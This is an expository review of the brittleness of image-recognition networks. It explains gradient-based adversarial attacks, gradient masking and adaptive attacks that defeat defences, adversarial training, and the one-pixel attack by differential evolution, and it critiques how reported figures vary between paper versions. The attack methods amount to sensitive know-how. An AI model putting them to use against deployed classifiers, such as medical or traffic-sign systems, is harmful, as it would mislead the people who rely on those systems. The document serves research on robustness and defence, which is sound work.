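# Brittleness of image-recognition networks: single-pixel attacks, missing world knowledge and the effect of scale

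## How image classifiers work and how small perturbations are measured

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns the name of what it shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them wrong. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy of Google. They gave a photograph of a panda to a network called GoogLeNet, which returned "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every colour value in the photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet returned "gibbon"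 with 99.3% confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples" for such pictures. In one demonstration, they altered varied photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". They also found that a picture altered to mislead one network often misled another with a different number of layers or different training images. After more than a decade of work on the problem, networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

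A classifier is brittle if it is accurate on ordinary test images but wrong after changes that should not matter.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A 32 by 32 pixel image therefore has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528. The values, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a single point $x$ in a space with one dimension per value, and changing the image moves that point.

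The network is a function from this point to a list of probabilities, one for each class it can name. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one score per class. These scores, $z_1$ to $z_K$, are the logits, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

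$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability.

To set the weights, the training procedure runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. In the example above, if the class with probability 0.67 is correct, the loss is about 0.41; if its probability were 1, the loss would be zero. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The procedure does not require the network's answer to stay the same when a training photograph changes slightly.

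A decision boundary separates the points that the network labels "cat" from the points it labels "dog". It is the surface on which the two classes tie for the highest probability. An image's label changes when its point crosses such a boundary, so how easily a small change can alter the label depends on how near the boundary is and whether someone can find a short path to it.

Two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur in nearly all the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is much larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it held 14,197,122 annotated images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. They also ran a yearly competition on a 1,000-category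 subset, which is what most researchers mean by ImageNet. The subset's photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one correct label. The 2010 version had roughly 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images. Many of the photographs contain objects from more than one category, so even a person would struggle to get near a perfect score, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

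### What counts as a small change

If $x'$ is an altered version of the image $x$, the perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$. The altered image is an adversarial example if someone has deliberately chosen $\delta$ so that the network errs while the correct answer stays the same. The last condition is hard to formalise because no formula states what a person would see, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, requires only that the distance between the two images be very small. This substitute works only if the limit is tight. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could be expected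 to classify the result correctly.

The limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they may change and by how much, and what they know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that every claim of robustness include a threat model, because without one no experiment could prove the claim false. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one specific wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attack uses the network's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or the label alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attacks, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

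Three measures of size are in common use. The L0 size is the number of pixels that change. The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

One example perturbation changes two pixels of a 32 by 32 image. In one pixel it raises red by 0.2, lowers green by 0.1 and raises blue by 0.2; in the other it lowers blue by 0.4. Four values have changed, but the L0 size is 2 because Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs. The L2 size is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the L-infinity size is 0.4. The table compares this perturbation with two others.

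| Perturbation of a 32 by 32 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-pixel example | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The black-to-white pixel and the faint change to the whole picture have almost the same Euclidean length, but other measures separate them. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, permits the faint change and rules out the single bright pixel. A pixel budget $k$ lets the attacker set $k$ pixels to any value. When $k$ is 1, as in the one-pixel attack, this budget permits the bright pixel and rules out the faint change. Whether a perturbation counts as small therefore depends on the measure, and a network that resists attacks under one of these limits may have no resistance under another.

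### Finding a perturbation with gradients

Random changes are a poor way to attack a network. Szegedy and colleagues tested them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 grey pixels. When noise made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth as strong, chosen for that particular network, made it misclassify every digit.

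The choice comes from the same gradients that drive training. In training, the image is fixed and the weights move. A white-box attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss depends on each value in the image. The result, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 picture. A positive slope means that brightening that value slightly raises the loss, and a negative slope means that darkening it does. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

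$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\varepsilon$ for the L-infinity limit. The formula uses only the sign of each slope because an L-infinity limit lets every value move by the full $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. As long as the slopes stay roughly constant, the loss rises most when every value moves as far as allowed in the direction that increases it. If three values have slopes of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the step changes them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01 and raises the loss by about $0.01 \times (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.026$. With thousands of values the increases add up, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this nearly linear behaviour. One such step changed the network's label for the panda to gibbon. On CIFAR-10, with a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the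 method raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Slopes do change along the way, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a step takes a value more than $\varepsilon$ away from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted value. (The attack is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the limit. For several images they repeated the search from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were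 close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conclusion is a conjecture, and it holds only where the gradients are informative.

### Robust accuracy and hidden gradients

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack used. It is very low for ordinary networks. For example, Salvatore and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 limit.

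Measured robust accuracy depends on the attacks used. The true figure is the share of images for which no permitted perturbation works, but nobody can check every perturbation. At 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate pictures for a single photograph. A successful attack shows that an image is certainly vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it falls as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues tested the same network, which they had trained to resist attack, against three attacks and found 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty.

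A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but proofs are much harder to get. In favourable cases, the proven bound is close to the accuracy measured under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%, which had 93.96% accuracy under the paper's own attacks.

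Weak attacks have repeatedly led researchers to overestimate defences. Defensive distillation, for example, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded against it on every image. A common cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The simplest way to do this is to multiply all the logits by 1,000. This preserves the order of the classes, and therefore every label, but brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The cross-entropy loss is then flat and its gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent cannot make progress. Croce and Hein found a published network whose training had accidentally given it this property. Its measured robust accuracy was 79.67% under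 an attack that used the standard loss, but 41.16% under one that used a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits.

Other defences break the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts these into defences that insert an operation with no usable derivative, defences that add randomness, and defences that chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes huge. Attackers can get around each kind. If a defence first passes the image through a cleaning filter $g$ that has no derivative but changes the picture little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker runs the filter normally but computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. An attack designed around a known defence like this is called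 an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obstructed gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part. They also list signs that a defence is only masking its gradients. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images, the attack's search is getting stuck and the network is not really robust.

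AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein put together, is an attempt to catch most of this without tailoring an attack to each defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself;
- the same search on a loss that divides differences between logits by other differences between logits, so that multiplying them all by 1,000 has no effect;
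- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks because each fails badly on some networks. On a network by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the attack using the scale-free loss left 0.00%. On one by Xiao and colleagues, FAB fooled it on no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The four together cut it to 18.50%, lower than any of them alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images. Across 49 networks from published defence papers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. It has since become the standard test for the public leaderboard that Croce,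 Andriushchenko and colleagues set up in *RobustBench*. They still invite adaptive attacks as a check, since defences could eventually overfit to the four attacks.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best trains the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and cut one network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its present form, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

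$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner part is the attack, a search for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the weights are adjusted to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, the procedure runs a few steps of projected gradient descent against the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The attacks must be recomputed for each batch because every update changes the network, and therefore which perturbations raise the loss most.

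A drawing by Mądry and colleagues shows why this requires more of a network than normal training does. A straight line separates two groups of points, and a small square around each point represents its permitted perturbations. Some squares cross the line, and the parts on the wrong side are adversarial examples. Separating whole squares takes a more winding line, which a small network may be unable to represent. When trained against projected gradient descent, their smallest networks returned the same class for every image. Training against the one-step method with a large $\varepsilon$ also failed, because the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images that this method produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

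Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training but 87.3% with adversarial training. The gain in robustness seems real, however. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients in this defence, and a network of the same kind had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original figure. By 2020, a variant trained with extra data reached 59.53%.

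### Worst cases, random corruptions and distribution shift

Everything so far concerns an attacker who searches for the worst permitted change. Two other problems are also called brittleness but involve no attacker.

One kind of perturbation is random corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or bad compression. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguish it from attacks, which concern the worst case. Corruption robustness is a network's average accuracy over corruptions chosen without regard to that network. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. The two measures can differ enormously. Carlini and colleagues note that a system that fails once in a billion random trials would almost certainly pass a million of them, while an attacker could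 search for the failure directly. To measure the average case, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet photographs and called the result ImageNet-C. On clean images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, about 55% of the older AlexNet's 43.5%, but on the corrupted images its errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's.

The other is distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it is used on. Nobody has altered the images in this case. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although people find the new ImageNet photographs about as easy to classify as the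 old ones.

The evidence mostly suggests that progress on one of these problems does not bring progress on all of them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that resistance to artificial changes, including attacks and corruptions, often brought little or no resistance to natural shifts. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. On sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person, they scored on average 6.7 percentage points above what their clean accuracy predicted. But their clean accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions still scored 8.5 points below a normally trained ResNet-50.

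## The single-pixel attack

With the smallest possible pixel budget, an attacker can change one pixel to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often this changes a network's answer. They report that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had earlier changed labels with one pixel, but only as a starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels, and without measuring how often one pixel was enough.

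For a chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the network's probability for that class as high as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \; p_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le 1$$

In a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker picks one of 1,024 positions and one of about 16.8 million colours, which gives roughly 17 billion possible pictures. That is too many to try routinely, but far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ pictures that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits. A greyscale MNIST digit has only 784 × 256 = 200,704 one-pixel variants, so a computer can check them all.

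Changing one pixel changes only three of the image's 3,072 coordinates. The attacker can therefore reach 1,024 three-dimensional slices of image space, one for each pixel, which all meet at the original image. The image is vulnerable if the network gives a different label to any point in these slices.

### Searching by differential evolution

Su and colleagues ran this search with differential evolution, a general-purpose method that keeps a collection of candidate solutions and combines them to find better ones. A gradient is a poor guide here because it describes the effect of a small change in a value, while a one-pixel attack usually needs a large change, at a position that can take only whole-number values. Differential evolution needs only the probabilities that the network returns, so the attack is black-box and also works on networks that have no usable gradient.

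Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values.

1. The program draws 400 candidates at random. Positions are equally likely anywhere in the picture, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, so extreme colours are common from the start.
2. It applies each candidate to a fresh copy of the image and records the probability of the target class. This is the candidate's fitness.
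3. For each of the 400 candidates it makes one child by combining three others picked at random.
4. It compares each child with the parent at the same place in the list and keeps whichever is fitter.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for at most 100 generations, and stops early if the target class reaches a set probability.

Step 3 is called mutation. If $c_{r1}$, $c_{r2}$ and $c_{r3}$ are the three randomly picked candidates, the child is

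$$c' = c_{r1} + F\,(c_{r2} - c_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5$$

Suppose the three candidates are (12, 20, 200, 40, 90), (18, 10, 250, 100, 30) and (14, 16, 150, 120, 70). Half the difference between the last two is (2, −3, 50, −10, −20). Adding this to the first gives the child (14, 17, 250, 30, 70), a strongly red pixel close to the first candidate's position.

Earlier versions of the paper have a plus sign inside the brackets, where the latest version has a minus sign. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because it would make the child in the example (28, 33, 400, 150, 140), which lies outside a 32 by 32 picture and has a red value far above the maximum of 255. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), a companion paper, prints the same plus sign but describes the step in words as adding the scaled difference between two candidates.

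The difference between candidates also sets the step size, so children land far away while the candidates are scattered over the picture, and the search becomes finer once the survivors cluster around a few promising places. The one-to-one contest in step 4 keeps the collection varied, because even a very good candidate can displace only its own parent.

Many forms of differential evolution also include crossover, in which the child takes some of its numbers from its parent. Su and colleagues left it out. In the companion paper on five-pixel attacks, they tried swapping positions or colours between parents and children and found no benefit. They suggest that a position and a colour work only as a pair.

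With 400 candidates and 100 generations, a full search queries the network 40,000 times. Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, or 31 to 50 generations.

### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network, and VGG16. They used two sets of test images, and the choice of set affected the results more than the choice of network.

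| Network | Clean accuracy | Success on Kaggle's images | Success on the original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 85.6% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 87.2% | 71.66% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 83.3% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The higher rates come from a version of the test set that the competition website Kaggle distributes. It holds 300,000 images, thirty times as many as the original, and Su and colleagues noticed that many had been rotated, clipped, blurred or had a few bad pixels added. Kaggle has not released the procedure it used to alter them. For each network, Su and colleagues took 500 of the images at random and ran nine targeted attacks on each, one for every other class. They counted an image as successfully attacked if any of the nine succeeded.

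They also kept images that the network had already misclassified, and treated the network's first answer as the label to change. Some successful attacks may therefore have turned a wrong answer into a right one. For the original test set, they used only correctly classified images, and the success rates fell to between a third and a half of the Kaggle figures.

The misclassified images cannot explain most of this drop. If the all-convolutional network's accuracy of 85.6% held for the Kaggle sample, about 14% of the images were misclassified. Even if the attack changed the label of every one of them, it must also have succeeded on about 63% of the rest, still nearly three times the rate on the original test set. Image quality probably accounts for much of the remaining drop. Su and colleagues note that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the cleaner originals, which makes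 their predictions harder to change. They also altered two of the networks slightly and retrained all three between the experiments, so the comparison is not exact. The most resistant network also differed between the experiments. It was VGG16 on Kaggle's images and the all-convolutional network on the originals.

The original test set is the better guide to brittleness because it contains ordinary images that the network classifies correctly. About a quarter to a third of them have a pixel that, when altered, changes the network's answer. Su and colleagues conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but only the Kaggle figures support that. If the retrained networks had about the same clean accuracy as before, as Su and colleagues intended, their robust accuracy against this attack was roughly 56% to 66%, though a longer search could lower it.

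On the original set, two ways of counting successful attacks gave similar results. A direct search for any wrong answer succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of images for the three networks. On a smaller sample, at least one of nine targeted attacks succeeded on 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% of images. Forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder, and those attacks succeeded 3.41% to 5.63% of the time, averaged over all targets.

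The attack succeeded mostly between similar classes. Changing one pixel often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For most pairs, the attack worked about equally well in both directions, with exceptions such as ships, which were misclassified as airplanes far more often than the reverse. But Su and colleagues also show a dog image from the Kaggle set that a one-pixel change could move into any of the other nine classes, each time with nearly 100% confidence.

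That picture is not typical. The three networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of 68% to 79% on Kaggle's images and 54% to 60% on the original test set. Part of the gap arises because the search on Kaggle's images continued until the wrong class reached 90%, while the search on the originals stopped as soon as the wrong class overtook the right one.

### The ImageNet result

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet on ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 16.04% of them. This figure is much less reliable than the CIFAR-10 ones. The latest version of the paper gives the sample size as 105 photographs, but an earlier version gives 150. With 105 photographs, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 10% to 24%.

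AlexNet was also a weak network, with a clean accuracy of 57.3% in this test, compared with about 76% for ResNet-50. Su and colleagues gave the search the same number of queries as on CIFAR-10, although an ImageNet picture has about 50 times as many pixels. More queries would probably have fooled the network on more photographs. However, Su and colleagues changed the pixel after shrinking each photograph to 227 by 227 pixels. A real attacker might control only the full-size photograph, and would then have to find a pixel whose effect survives the shrinking.

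The average confidence in the wrong answer was 22.91%. A uniform output over 1,000 classes would give each class only 0.1%, so AlexNet's output after the attack was not nearly uniform, as Su and colleagues describe it. A simpler explanation for the low confidence, which they also mention, is that the search on ImageNet only lowered the probability of the correct class and was not rewarded for raising that of any particular wrong class.

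### Why sources quote different figures

The paper's main figures changed over several versions before its journal publication in 2019. The abstract of the first version of *One-Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, from October 2017, reports success on 73.8% of test images with 98.7% average confidence. By February 2018, Su and colleagues had lowered these figures to 68.36% and 73.22% and reported a success rate of 41.22% on 600 ImageNet photographs. They called the first set of images the CIFAR-10 test dataset, but in a later version they identified it as Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test dataset, added results on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and replaced the ImageNet figure with 16.04%.

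The latest version changes the rate for Network in Network from 72.85% to 71.66%, which lowers the average over the three networks to 67.97%. Some surveys still give the older numbers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives 70.97% with 97.47% confidence, while *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the latest rates for both sets. A rate near 70% nearly always refers to Kaggle's altered images. The early confidence figures, all above 97%, are best ignored.

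### What random search achieves

On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with a simple random attack, which picks a pixel and a colour at random and tries again if the label stays the same. The random attack succeeded on 49.70% of the images for the all-convolutional network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. Differential evolution had a higher success rate on all three networks, but on the first two the random attack's rate was more than half as high.

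The implications of this depend on the number of guesses, which the paper reports inconsistently. Su and colleagues write that random search made 100 attempts per image, but in the next paragraph they write that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. That is twice the 40,000 that 400 candidates over 100 generations allow.

The difference between the two readings is large. If a share $q$ of all possible one-pixel changes would alter an image's label, then $n$ random attempts find at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For an even chance of changing the label within 100 attempts, about one change in 145 has to work, but within 80,000 attempts, one in 115,000 is enough. On the first reading, many images are so close to a decision boundary that a stray bright pixel could plausibly move them across it by accident. On the second, the harmful changes are rare and an attacker has to look for them,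 although an image would still have about 150,000 of them among its 17 billion one-pixel variants.

The number of pixels that can each change the network's answer varies widely between images. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a tool that finds such pixels by analysing the network's computations. In 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it found one such pixel in one image and 47 in another.

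The VGG16 result also shows that a weak attack can overstate a network's robustness. VGG16 looks far more robust than the other two networks under random search, but most of that lead disappears under differential evolution, which succeeded on 63.53% of VGG16's images and about 70% of the others'.

### How small is one pixel?

The single-pixel attack changes less than 0.1% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but the change can be large in Euclidean length. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), about the same as moving every value in the picture by 8/255.

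On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255, roughly half the change from black to white. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the average Euclidean length of the change was at least 0.84 to 0.98, about the same as changing every value in the picture by 4/255.

The comparison changes with resolution. A square picture with $s$ pixels on each side has $3s^2$ values, so moving all of them by $\varepsilon$ gives a length of $\sqrt{3}\,s\,\varepsilon$. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a length of $\sqrt{3}$, so the two lengths are equal when $\varepsilon = 1/s$. This is about 8/255 for a 32 by 32 picture and just over 1/255 for a 224 by 224 picture. A typical limit for attacks on the larger pictures is 4/255, which allows a length of about 6.1, and changing a single pixel can give little more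 than a quarter of that length.

The one-pixel attack therefore changes only one pixel, but the length of the perturbation is not small, and the attack works best on tiny images. The lower success rate on ImageNet is consistent with this, although the different network and the short search could also have lowered it.

Attacks of equal length can also differ in power. An attack on the whole picture at 8/255 can bring an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy down to 0%, while a one-pixel attack of the same length or less leaves more than half of the test images correctly classified. The whole-picture attacker can adjust 3,072 values, compared with three for the one-pixel attacker. Still, the one-pixel result led Su and colleagues to question whether the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, which relies on many small effects adding up, is needed.

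Su and colleagues prefer to measure a change by the number of pixels altered rather than by its length, because they expect a change to fewer pixels to be easier to hide. In a companion paper, they concede that a single pixel can be hard to hide because it carries the entire strength of the attack, so they spread a fainter change over five pixels. Even when the altered pixel is visible, the picture is still an adversarial example, whatever the length of the change, because a person who notices one odd pixel on a picture of a frog still sees a frog.

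### How the change spreads through a network

The networks in these experiments are convolutional. Each unit in an early layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture, often 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. The output of one filter across the whole picture is a feature map. A unit's receptive field, the patch of the picture that can influence it, grows from layer to layer. With 3 by 3 filters, a changed pixel affects a 3 by 3 block of each feature map in the first layer and a 5 by 5 block in the second, and in deep layers it can affect every position.

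Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced this process in a residual network (ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the original and the altered picture through the network and compared the feature maps at every layer. Their propagation map for layer $i$ records the largest difference across all the filters at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \big| FM_{i,k} - FM^{\mathrm{adv}}_{i,k} \big|$$

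$FM_{i,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ for the original picture, and $FM^{\mathrm{adv}}_{i,k}$ is the one for the altered picture. The absolute-value bars are missing from the 2019 text, but Vargas and Su include them in the 2020 workshop version. In one successful attack that they show in detail, the difference begins as a small spot, grows and fades several times through the layers, and finally strongly affects more than a quarter of the last feature map.

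The spread of this difference through the network does not explain why some attacks succeed and others fail. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where the attack did not work. In one picture the difference faded almost to nothing by the last layer. In a second it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in the correct answer fell from 99% to 52%. In a third it also spread strongly, yet confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the average size of the difference did not separate the two groups either. The successful attacks did tend to lie nearer the centre of the picture.

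A convolutional network readily amplifies a one-pixel change, but the label changes only if the disturbance leaves a wrong class with a higher score than the right one. The maps do not show which class the disturbance favours.

Vargas and Su's other experiment tested how much the exact position of the changed pixel matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet and on LeNet, a much older and smaller network, and counted only images that the network had classified correctly. For each successful attack, they applied the same change to the original image once at a random pixel, and separately at a random one of the eight pixels adjacent to the attacked one.

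| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken by the full search | 59% | 33% |
| Of those, also broken at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Of those, also broken at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

A pixel change that fools a network rarely works elsewhere in the picture, but its position need not be exact. The change still works almost a third of the time when it is moved by one pixel with no further search, and this rate is nearly the same for two very different networks. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, not individual pixels or units.

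This is plausible because, of the nine 3 by 3 patches that contain a given pixel, six also contain the pixel beside it and four contain the pixel diagonally next to it, so a shifted change reaches many of the same units. But those units apply different weights to the shifted change, which may be why two thirds of the shifted attacks fail. Given that failure rate, Vargas and Su overstate the result when they call adjacent pixels equally vulnerable. The pattern may also arise because neighbouring pixels usually lie on the same part of the object, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

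The clustering of vulnerable pixels may also help explain why differential evolution beats random search. If a promising position usually has others next to it, differential evolution can exploit this, unlike random search, because it takes smaller steps as its candidates gather.

### Later studies

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveys 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Much of the later work makes the search more efficient. RISOPA adds gradient information and runs up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution with a similar success rate, but it needs partial access to the model. OPPSLA automatically generates a small program that selects which pixels to try next, and it needs about a third as many queries. A third method, for high-resolution pictures, roughly halves the number of queries.

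Other researchers have applied the attack to medical images. Several of the studies concern an IBM network that looks for dividing cells in patches of breast tissue, which matters in cancer diagnosis. In the study that Morshed and colleagues describe, changing one pixel made the network miss dividing cells with a success rate of 91%, and its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Making it report dividing cells in normal tissue was harder. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels. Another study in their review used medical images as small as 28 by 28 pixels, and colour images were easier to attack than grey ones. A single pixel has a large influence in images this small, so the results provide little evidence about full-resolution scans.

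Morshed and colleagues doubt that the attack is much of a threat outside the laboratory. Most of the studies assume that the attacker can set an exact pixel value in the image the network receives, but sensor noise, changing light, compression and resizing can spoil a one-pixel change before then. One group did attack traffic-sign recognition physically, and succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. In the abstract of their review, however, Morshed and colleagues describe one pixel as able to "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", which does not fit the rates that Su and colleagues measured on the original CIFAR-10 test set or on ImageNet.

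The evidence is also narrow. Most of the 32 studies rely on small pictures such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, only four used highly diverse images, and only two released their full code. The studies differ so much in networks, images and attack settings that Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by their published success rates.

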